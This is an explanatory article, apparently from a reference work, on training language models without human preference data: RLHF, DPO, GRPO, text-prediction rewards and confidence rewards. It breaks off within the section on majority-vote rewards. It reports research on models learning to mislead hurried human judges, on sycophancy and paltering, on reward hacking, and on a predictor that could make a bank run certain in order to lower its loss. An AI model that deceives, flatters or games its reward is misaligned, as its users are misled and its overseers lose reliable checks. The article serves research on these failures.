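# Training language models without human preference data, and what the objectives optimise

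## What is human preference training, and what counts as doing without it?

Human preference training trains a language model to give the kind of answers people like. Paid workers or users compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers then train the model to produce more answers like those chosen. This technique is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The release of ChatGPT made RLHF famous, and it remains a standard part of building chat assistants.

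Researchers have since proposed many objectives that don't use human comparisons. Some reward a model for being confident or for agreeing with itself. Others have it label its own training data or write its own exercises, and a few reward novelty or the influence that a human user keeps over events. Most of these proposals keep the methods of human preference training and change only the source of the reward, so this section begins with those methods.

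### From text prediction to an assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. Software splits a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and training raises the probability that the model assigns to the token that actually comes next. The resulting base model is poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the research institute Ai2, answers the same prompt in two sentences. All the training that follows text prediction and produces this change is called post-training.

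Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the recipe that later work took as its model. Their team at OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, in these steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
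2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers that models had written. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.
3. The team fitted a reward model to the comparisons. A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, its estimate of how much a labeller would like the answer.
4. On about 31,000 prompts without any human labels, the assistant wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning pushed the assistant towards higher scores.

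In the last step, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning it is treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 85% of the time, and they even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. The preference data were fairly noisy. Two labellers agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time, and reward models were 69.6% accurate at predicting the choices of labellers outside their training set. Ouyang and colleagues say these preferences were those of their labellers and researchers, not "human values" in any broader sense.

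### The formulas

Comparisons are not yet scores. The bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that people choose between answers with some randomness:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response in a comparison and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

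The rest of the mathematics uses three quantities from information theory. Entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, measures how spread out a distribution is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of 0.08 bits. Low entropy in a policy means high confidence. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, measures how far $p$ has moved from $q$. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Mutual information, $I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$, is how much knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. It is used later for rewards that concern a person's influence on the future.

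A policy that simply maximised the reward model's score would soon find answers on which the reward model is wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the one that has learnt from demonstrations:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

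The number $\beta$ sets the price of drift. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note, this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. We can check the solution by writing the objective in terms of $\pi^*$, which gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

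So the best policy is a reweighted version of the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives one answer a probability of 1% and another 99%, and the first earns one point more reward. The first answer's probability rises to 2.7% with $\beta=1$ and to 60% with $\beta=0.2$. An answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero probability whatever its reward. The derivation doesn't depend on $r$ coming from people, so the same formula describes the target when $r$ is a program test, a vote among the model's own answers or a measure of its confidence.

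Reaching the target takes an algorithm. Policy gradient methods sample rollouts and change the parameters so that each rollout becomes more or less probable in proportion to its advantage, the amount by which it scored above expectation. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which estimates the expected score with an extra network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did away with that network. Its group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other:

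$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar r$ is the average reward of the $G$ rollouts, and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of their rewards. Every token of rollout $i$ receives this advantage. The method also limits the size of each update and subtracts a KL penalty, as above. DeepSeek sampled 64 rollouts per question and scored them with a reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a simpler variant in which a rollout earns 1 if its answer matches a key and 0 otherwise. If two of eight rollouts are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. GRPO needs one number per rollout, which can come from any source, so it is easy to try a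 new reward.

### Why people look for a replacement

Lambert estimates that one human comparison in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while the same judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models on some 3 million human preference labels, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). At Lambert's lowest price, that many labels would cost about three million dollars. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that reliable human supervision also becomes harder to get as models approach or pass the experts in a field. Lambert still sees reasons to keep human data. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, whereas AI labels are consistent but carry biases that get into the model. He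 adds that companies still regard human data as a competitive advantage.

Another complaint is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts the best-known evidence, a finding by Sharma and colleagues that labellers in a set of comparisons collected by Anthropic were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

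Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a bias in the labels becomes a habit of the model, and the closed-form optimum makes the core of it easy to see. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse what the user believes. When $\beta$ is large, so that training moves the model only a little, that share changes by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{endorse}}-\bar r_{\text{other}}\big)$$

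where the bars denote average rewards. Endorsement spreads whenever endorsing answers score higher on average, even by a small margin, and a lower $\beta$ makes it spread faster. The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose is a penalty on agreement, derived as the smallest correction to the reward that stops sycophancy from growing. It leaves the human comparisons in place. Sycophancy is thus an argument for repairing preference training at least as much as for abandoning it.

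The complaint most relevant to AI safety is that people reward what looks right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and ten to judge a program. After RLHF, their approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. They also accepted more wrong outputs. When the question-answering reward model was trained on human judgements of the same task, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before RLHF. For programs, acceptance of wrong outputs rose by 18.3 points. The question-answering model had learnt to pick or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and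 failed in less obvious places.

Small models and hurried judges limit how widely this result applies. It is also limited because the programming experiment did not use a reward model fitted to human judgements. Wen and colleagues had too few judgements of programs to fit one, so they imitated a hasty reviewer by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. Training on this mechanical reward still produced programs that fooled people. The problem is optimising against a weak check, and a replacement for human preferences can be a weak check too.

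*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports similar results. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, which the paper counts as a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which is misleading someone with statements that are literally true. These figures describe the wording of answers, so they provide less evidence than the 2024 experiment about whether anyone came to believe something false.

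### Where each training signal comes from

"Without human feedback" can mean several things, because human judgement can enter through the reward $r$ or the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, both of which appear in the closed-form optimum.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, looks at first like a departure. It has no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The trick is to solve the optimum for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and to put this into the Bradley–Terry formula. The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels, which leaves a loss that one can minimise on the comparisons directly:

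$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

People still chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, so DPO is human preference training with one component fewer.

A verifiable reward comes from a mechanical check, such as a match with a known solution or a passed program test, so no one has to compare answers. But people still have to produce the answer key. In the reading test that Wen, Zhong and colleagues used, the "correct" choice is the verdict of three to five people who read without a time limit, and the programming problems come with an average of 34 human-made tests each. Developers also seldom rely on keys alone. According to Lambert, the final training stage of DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that did much to popularise verifiable rewards, combined these rewards with reward models for general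 preferences.

With AI feedback, a model compares the answers instead of a person. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version, people write a list of principles, and a language model picks whichever of two answers fits a given principle better. People still supply the principles, and human preferences often enter indirectly through the model that does the judging. Rafailov and colleagues describe this line of work as using models already tuned with human feedback to generate further preference data.

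The remaining signals are those that a model or a body of text can supply. An intrinsic reward is computed from the model's own probabilities, answers or learning, with no outside check. He and colleagues divide label-free rewards for checkable tasks into intrinsic ones and external ones, which draw on unlabelled text or on problems whose solutions are easier to verify than to find. Wen, Ankner and colleagues have a base model label its own data, but they supply the wording of the task and a rule about which labels contradict each other. The empowerment objective in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) requires human-written programs and a threshold that the researchers choose.

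All of these methods depend on human input, since every base model learnt from human writing, so a narrower test is more useful. A method does without human preference data if no one's judgement of which of two answers is better reaches the policy, whether directly, through a reward model or judge that learnt from such judgements, or through the starting model. DPO fails this test, while training against an answer key passes. AI feedback passes only if the judge never had preference training. A confidence reward passes if training starts from a base model, but not if it starts from a finished chat assistant that preferences have already shaped. The table applies the test to the reward alone and assumes that training starts from a base model.

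| Objective | Source of the signal | Human input that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | The next token in existing text | The text, and the choice of what to include |
| Reward model with reinforcement learning | A network fitted to people's comparisons | Comparisons, demonstrations, labelling instructions |
| Direct preference optimisation | The comparisons themselves | Comparisons |
| Verifiable reward | A match with a key, or a passed test | Problems, reference answers, tests |
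| AI feedback | A language model's choice between two answers | Written principles; often the judge's own preference training |
| Confidence reward | The policy's own token probabilities | Prompts |
| Majority vote | The most frequent final answer among several rollouts | Prompts with a short final answer, and a rule for matching answers |
| Random or deliberately wrong reward | Chance, or a false label | Prompts; for false labels, the means of producing them |
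| Self-labelling | Labels that the base model can predict from one another | Unlabelled examples, task wording, a consistency rule |
| Self-set tasks | Problems that a model writes, scored by a vote or a program | The rule for a good problem, and the means of checking answers |
| Reward for predicting unlabelled text | Agreement with the text that follows | The text |
| Novelty or curiosity | A measure of how new or surprising something is to the model | The definition of "new", and the setting to explore |
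| Human empowerment | An estimate of a person's influence on what comes next | Human-written programs, and a threshold |

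## What does a model trained only to predict text optimise?

Every objective in the table above can start from a base model, so the base model's own objective comes first. Text prediction scores a model only on the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. The standard score is the log loss, which training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal L(q)=-\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\sum_t\log q(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

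Here $q$ is the model, $\mathcal D$ is the training text and $x_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before position $t$. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the model gives the actual token a probability of 1, the loss at that position is 0. The loss is 0.69 nats at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 nats at 0.01.

### The best possible predictor

Take a single context, and let $p(y)$ be the share of cases in which $y$ follows it in the training text. The expected loss then splits into the entropy and the KL divergence of the previous section:

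$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy of the text does not depend on the model, and the divergence is zero only when $q=p$. So the best predictor assigns every continuation a probability equal to its frequency in the text. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) states the same result in terms of cross-entropy, the left-hand side of the formula. The formula has no term for whether a continuation is true or kind.

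Suppose that many texts raise the question of why summer is warmer than winter, and that 70% of them give the common wrong answer, that the Earth is then closer to the sun. The other 30% correctly mention the tilt of its axis. If we treat each answer as a single token, the expected losses are:

| Probability on the misconception | Probability on the truth | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.61 |
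| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.64 |

The model that gives most of the probability to the true answer scores worst, and training would push its probability for the misconception back towards 0.7. At that probability, a user gets the misconception 70% of the time if the software samples from the model's distribution, and every time if it always picks the most probable token.

The model can still learn the truth. The frequencies depend on the context, and after a page of an astronomy textbook nearly all continuations mention the tilt. To predict both the textbook and the chat forum, a model must learn the right answer, the popular wrong one, and which kind of writer tends to give each. Most prompts that people type never occur word for word in the training text, so the data give no frequencies for what follows them, and the loss does not determine how the model generalises to them.

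### Can a prompt alone produce an assistant?

If a model already has the knowledge, a well-chosen context might be enough to bring it out. The simplest way is to put a few examples of good question-and-answer exchanges before the user's question, so that a helpful answer becomes the likely continuation. Ouyang and colleagues tried this with GPT-3 in 2022. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time without the examples and 71% of the time with them, so the prompt closed part of the gap.

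Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, argued that a prompt could close nearly all of the gap between base models and their chat versions. They compared the two token by token and found that both favoured the same token at most positions. The differences were largely in style, such as greetings, transitions and disclaimers. Their method, URIAL, puts a short description of the assistant and three fixed examples before every question. On their own test set, with GPT-4 as the main judge, base models prompted this way matched or beat some chat versions of the same models.

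Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on an established benchmark of multi-turn conversation. It did worse than fine-tuning on instructions, especially with stronger base models. Adding more and better examples to the prompt narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured several base models before and after imitation training on instructions, though for a different purpose. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Qwen3-4B-Base went from 30.6% to 77.8% and Llama-3.2-3B-Base from 4.2% to 59.4%. Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25%, and a score of 4.2% can't reflect ignorance alone. The model must often have failed to answer in a form the test could read. This supports Lin's claim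 that much of the knowledge is already in the base model, and it also shows that a bare prompt is an unreliable way to get at it.

Base models differ a good deal in how well they follow a prompt. In *PretrainZero*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2025) could ask Qwen3 base models to reason and then put an answer in a box from the first step, while SmolLM3-3B-Base needed 100 steps of preparatory training. One likely reason is that developers now add question-and-answer material to the last phase of text prediction. Li and colleagues took part of their data from a collection made for that phase. A recent base model may thus have been trained on a lot of text that resembles an assistant's, which would make prompts more effective but make the model a poor test of what training on ordinary human writing would produce.

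### Predictors as simulators

To predict a text well, a model has to infer who is writing it. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, developed this into a general view of language models. On this view, a model resembles the laws of physics because it computes how any text develops from its present state. The characters in the text, which janus calls simulacra, can have goals and make plans that the model simulating them need not share. For example, the model continues an interview with a patient doctor by simulating the doctor, and a ransom note by simulating a kidnapper. A model trained for prediction can in principle simulate agents with any aim and any level of skill.

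The view suggests an argument for safety. Log loss measures how well a model predicts text that already exists. A model cannot lower its loss by persuading or pleasing anyone or by gaining influence, because none of this changes the text. People who want useful work from such a model would only have to describe the right author. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) gave the most careful version of this argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They considered prediction the easiest inner alignment problem they knew of, where inner alignment means that the trained network pursues the objective it was scored on. They also thought that choosing the context carefully was the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models.

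Much of the same work is about how the plan could fail. One problem is that the author is uncertain from the prompt alone. Suppose a user asks the model to continue a mathematical paper that is better than any in existence. If only one paper in a thousand has an AI author, but an AI is 10,000 times as likely as a human to write at this level, Bayes' rule gives a 91% probability that an AI wrote the paper. The model would then predict what an AI would write, and that AI might have harmful aims. Hubinger and colleagues suggest contexts that make a human author more plausible, such as a world in which AI development has stopped. This remedy gets harder to apply the further the requested work exceeds human ability.

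Another weakness is that a low loss reveals little about what happens inside the network. Two networks can make the same predictions on all the training text and behave differently on a new prompt. One of them might predict well only because doing so served some other goal during training. Hubinger and colleagues think this is unlikely because prediction is a simple goal. Their argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured it. The simulator view is a convincing account of what log loss rewards, and it fits the way Llama 3.1 405B Base ran on from George W. Bush to the governor of Florida. It is much less certain that the view holds for any particular trained network.

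### Predictions that change what they predict

The safety argument also assumes that the text would have been the same without the prediction. Hubinger and colleagues discuss what happens when the prediction changes the outcome. Suppose a system publishes the probability $q$ of a run on a bank, and savers read the forecast. Let $f(q)$ be the chance of a run after forecast $q$, so that a forecast is accurate when $f(q)=q$. If a forecast of 40% leads to a run in 40% of cases, and a forecast of 99% leads to one in 99% of cases, both are perfectly calibrated, but their expected log losses are 0.67 and 0.06 nats. A system that chose between them to minimise log loss would announce 99% and make a run almost certain, because the outcome is then easier to predict.

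Ordinary text prediction does not give a model an incentive to influence what it predicts, because the corpus is fixed before training starts. The incentive would appear if developers trained a model on the results of its own published forecasts. It could also appear if a model's output kept being published on the web and included in its later training data, although the link between a token and its reward would be indirect and weak.

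A milder effect, which needs no incentive, is that the model reproduces patterns in its training text. When a prompt says that an AI system will speak next, the best predictor makes deception as likely as it is in writing about AI systems, which includes a good deal of fiction and warnings about machines that deceive people. Similarly, each token the model produces in a conversation becomes context for the next, so once an answer contains a mistake, a likely continuation is that the same speaker defends it.

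### Rewarding reasoning that predicts text

Since 2025, several groups have kept the training text the same but changed the objective. The model first writes out its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, and reinforcement learning then rewards the model according to how well it predicts the text that follows. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes the general difference, which is that log loss fits a model to a fixed outside dataset, whereas reinforcement learning works on what the model itself generates.

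Under log loss, every token the model learns from belongs to an existing text. Here, only the prediction has a text to match. The model generates the reasoning itself, and training strengthens whatever reasoning raises the score. The simulator argument's claim that training never selects tokens for their effects therefore does not apply to the reasoning. The predictions can still be checked against the corpus, which is why He and colleagues do not count these rewards as intrinsic.

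#### Reinforcement Pre-Training

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest version, RPT. Given "Electric force grows with charge", the model reasons about what might follow, then gives a final prediction, here "size". The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise.

This has a different optimum from ordinary prediction, despite looking like the same task with some thinking time. In the example of the seasons, a policy that gives the misconception with probability $a$ gets an average reward of $0.7a+0.3(1-a)$. This is highest at $a=1$, where the model never gives the right answer, whereas a model that minimises log loss would give it 30% of the time. A KL penalty would reduce this effect, but Dong and colleagues set theirs to zero.

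Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learnt to reason from DeepSeek R1's output, to reason before predicting the next token. The training text was Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions. Many tokens are easy to guess, so a small model first selected the positions where its own predictions were uncertain. The policy generated eight rollouts for each of these positions, and GRPO compared them. On the easiest of three sets of held-out positions, next-token accuracy rose from 41.6% for the starting model without reasoning to 45.1% after RPT, and on the hardest it rose from 20.4% to 23.8%. When the starting model had to reason first, its accuracy was only 3.3% and 1.4%, so much of the training went into learning an unfamiliar task.

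The gains carried over to other tests. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines. After further training with verifiable rewards, the RPT model scored 58.3% on 200 held-out questions and the original model 52.7%, a difference of about eleven questions. Continuing to train the original model with log loss on the same text cut its score from 51.2% to 10.7%. This drop is limited evidence against ordinary prediction, because it mainly shows that imitating short written solutions can ruin a model that relies on long reasoning. Dong and colleagues say they have not yet tested a base model or text outside mathematics.

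#### RLP: credit for a better probability

Hatamizadeh and colleagues give credit by degrees. Their reward for a piece of reasoning $c$ is the rise in the log probability of the true next token:

$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log\bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The second term comes from $\bar p$, a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. If reasoning raises the probability of the actual next token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is 0.92 nats. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69 nats. Averaged over the text, the reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy, so it is highest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the text, as with log loss. In the seasons example, the ideal reasoning gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. RLP therefore avoids the all-or-nothing answer that RPT rewards, but it still doesn't reward an answer for being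 true.

The slow copy has less influence than the formula suggests. As in GRPO, the update compares each reasoning chain with the average of its group. The slow copy's term is the same for the whole group, so it cancels. The update therefore depends on whether a chain predicts better than the other chains in its group. If all of them made the prediction worse than no reasoning would, training would still strengthen the least harmful one.

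The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and a billion tokens of general text, with the reward applied at one random position per document. A comparison model continued ordinary prediction on the same text. The RLP model scored 36.0 overall on eight tests of mathematics and science, and the comparison model scored 30.9. The lead was almost entirely in science. The averages were 38.1 and 36.9 on the five mathematics tests, and 39.7 and 32.0 on the three science tests. Part of the science gap came from ordinary prediction lowering the comparison model's MMLU score from 50.1% to 42.0%.

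Reasoning also takes far more computation than reading. With the settings Hatamizadeh and colleagues prefer, the model writes up to 16 chains of 2,048 tokens to predict one token. They therefore ran a fairer test with equal total computation, in which ordinary prediction got 6 billion tokens and RLP got 170 million. RLP still scored higher, by 43.4 to 38.0. It also beat RPT by 42.9 to 35.7 in a similar comparison, though RLP's own developers ran that test. When chains were limited to 64 tokens, RLP's overall score was 11.5, far below that of the base model before RLP training.

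Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2's overall score rose from 42.8 to 61.3 after only 250 million tokens of RLP. The model had already trained on 19.8 trillion tokens, so it probably learnt to use what it knew and to answer in the expected way, rather than learning so much new science from so little text. Its score on AMC23, a mathematics competition, fell from 70.6% to 57.2%. After the versions with and without RLP had gone through the same post-training, the RLP version's overall lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8.

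#### RLPT: predicting whole sentences

Single tokens can be arbitrary, and a sentence is closer to an idea. In a method called RLPT, Li and colleagues at Tencent have the model predict the next sentence, or a missing sentence from the text on both sides of it. Exact matches would be very rare for whole sentences, so a second language model checks whether the prediction means the same as the real text.

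The first version of this reward gave credit only when a prediction had the same content as the next sentence and nothing more. Sentences vary from a single formula to half a proof, so the model lost credit for sensible predictions that continued past the end of the sentence. The team then gave the judge several of the following sentences and accepted any prediction that matched the beginning of that passage. Rewards became steadier, responses grew longer and results in mathematics improved.

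RLPT raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 59.7% to 64.8% on MMLU-Pro, from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 20.6% to 27.2% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. Llama-3.2-3B-Base gained 11.6 points on GPQA-Diamond but did not improve on MMLU. The baseline for each figure is the same model after imitation training on instructions. There is no comparison with a model trained on the same text with ordinary next-token prediction, so the figures don't separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra text.

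Of the three, RLPT also has the weakest claim to avoiding human preferences. Nobody compares answers for it, but an instruction-tuned model filters the web text and a language model judges the matches, and either may have had preference training. The judge is also less strict than an exact-match check, so a policy might find vague sentences that the judge accepts too easily.

#### Ordinary text and later training

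Dong and colleagues had used clean mathematical solutions, so it was unclear whether their recipe would work on ordinary text. Xing and colleagues tried it on Wikipedia with Qwen3-4B-Base. Training broke down when they chose uncertain tokens as targets, as RPT does, and choosing positions at random worked better. An uncertain token in a mathematical solution usually marks a difficult step, but in an encyclopedia it may be a date, a name or an error that no reasoning could predict. All rollouts in a group then fail, and the model learns nothing.

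Xing and colleagues' own method, PretrainZero, lets the model choose which words to hide. The reward for a choice rises as the model fills the gap less often, but is zero if the model never fills it. With eight attempts, a gap filled once gives a reward of 0.875, and a gap filled every time or never gives 0. This steers training towards words that the model finds difficult but can sometimes predict. PretrainZero starts from a base model and needs no instruction data and no judge, so it is the clearest example among these methods of training without human preference data. The team presented it as a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

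Three of the four groups found that their gains shrank once the models also received training with verifiable rewards.

| Work | Starting model and text | Gain from the text-based reward | Gain left after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues (RPT) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, competition mathematics | 5.1 points on 200 held-out questions | 5.6 |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues (RLP) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, general text | 5.2 points overall, against ordinary prediction | 2.6 |
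| Li and colleagues (RLPT) | Qwen3-4B-Base after instruction data, web text and questions | 6.6 points on AIME 2024 | 2.3 |
| Xing and colleagues (PretrainZero) | Qwen3-4B-Base, Wikipedia | 8.4 points on MMLU-Pro | 2.4 |

The rows use different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They suggest that later training would have supplied half or more of the benefit anyway, probably the habit of reasoning at length before answering. The remaining gain is two or three points, and it came without any new answer keys.

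Later papers have extended and criticised the idea. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) combines the two objectives, using an exact-match reward on uncertain tokens and log loss on the rest. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies RPT to looped models, which refine a prediction through repeated internal computation instead of written reasoning. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) argues that next-token prediction supplies only a pseudo-reward, because raw text contains no objective means of verification. Its own method returns to reasoning problems with checkable answers.

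### What a reward for prediction leaves open

All these rewards favour reasoning that makes text easier to predict. In a proof or a physics textbook, this is usually correct reasoning, because the next line follows from the previous ones. Elsewhere, the most useful reasoning may be about the author. In one example from Dong and colleagues, the RPT model's reasoning covers what educational texts usually say after "we can go over some" and the document's use of headings. Such reasoning can help with prediction but has little to do with the mathematics.

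A reward for probability can also invite reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. According to Dong and colleagues, an earlier method called Quiet-STaR, which rewarded reasoning that helped prediction, tended to produce reasoning that repeated the target token. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) examines a related set-up where one model writes a forecast and another uses it to assign a probability to the real continuation. A forecast could raise that probability without predicting any content, by filling the context with likely phrases or imitating the expected format. The paper tests for such shortcuts with fixed controls, but does not train a model on the reward. It warns that a model optimised directly for the score might find other shortcuts.

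Requiring an exact match closes off most of these routes, but it doesn't determine which texts are worth predicting. A model gets the same reward for correctly predicting the next line of a phishing email as for the next line of a proof. What it learns to predict therefore depends on the choice of corpus. Dong and colleagues chose competition mathematics, Xing and colleagues chose Wikipedia, and Li and colleagues used an instruction-tuned model to filter web pages for quality. They report gains in mathematics, science, reasoning and general knowledge, where responses are scored against known answers. For a request with many acceptable replies, such as advice to a friend, a text-based reward can only favour the reply that some author happened to write.

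## What does rewarding a model for confidence or self-agreement do?

Unlike the rewards at the end of the previous section, intrinsic rewards don't compare a model's output with text that someone else wrote. They rely on the assumption that a model is more often right when its confidence in an answer is high or when it repeatedly reaches the same answer. He et al. sort these rewards into two families. Confidence rewards use the token probabilities within a single rollout, and agreement rewards compare the final answers of several rollouts.

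### Confidence rewards

Suppose a rollout $y$ has $|y|$ tokens, and let $p_t$ be the model's distribution over the next token at position $t$. The simplest confidence reward is the negative of the average entropy:

$$r_{\text{entropy}}(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}H(p_t)$$

The reward reaches its maximum of zero when the model gives a single token all the probability at every position. Researchers call training on this reward entropy minimisation. He et al. trace the idea to 2004 work on classifiers, and *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal et al. with the first study of it in the post-training of language models.

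Self-certainty measures how far the model's distribution is from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

$$r_{\text{certainty}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t)$$

Self-certainty is related to entropy, but the two measures can differ on which of two distributions is more confident. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. If the model gives one token 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17 nats and the self-certainty is 2.08. If it splits nearly everything evenly between two tokens and leaves 0.01% for each of the others, the entropy rises to 0.70 nats, but the self-certainty also rises, to 3.57. Self-certainty mostly rewards a model for ruling tokens out, so it can be high even when the model splits its probability evenly between two continuations. It also has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as the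 probabilities of the unlikely tokens approach zero.

A third option is the probability of the whole rollout:

$$r_{\text{probability}}(x,y)=\prod_{t}p_t(y_t)$$

Rewarding a model for the total probability it assigns to its own answer favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 90%, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of 35% and one of 50 tokens has 0.5%. Averaging the log probability over the tokens removes the direct penalty on length, but then a model can raise its score by adding text that is easy to predict.

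### Agreement rewards

The usual agreement reward is the majority vote. The model answers the same question several times, and a program extracts the final answers and finds the most frequent one, $\operatorname{maj}(Y)$, which needn't have more than half of the votes:

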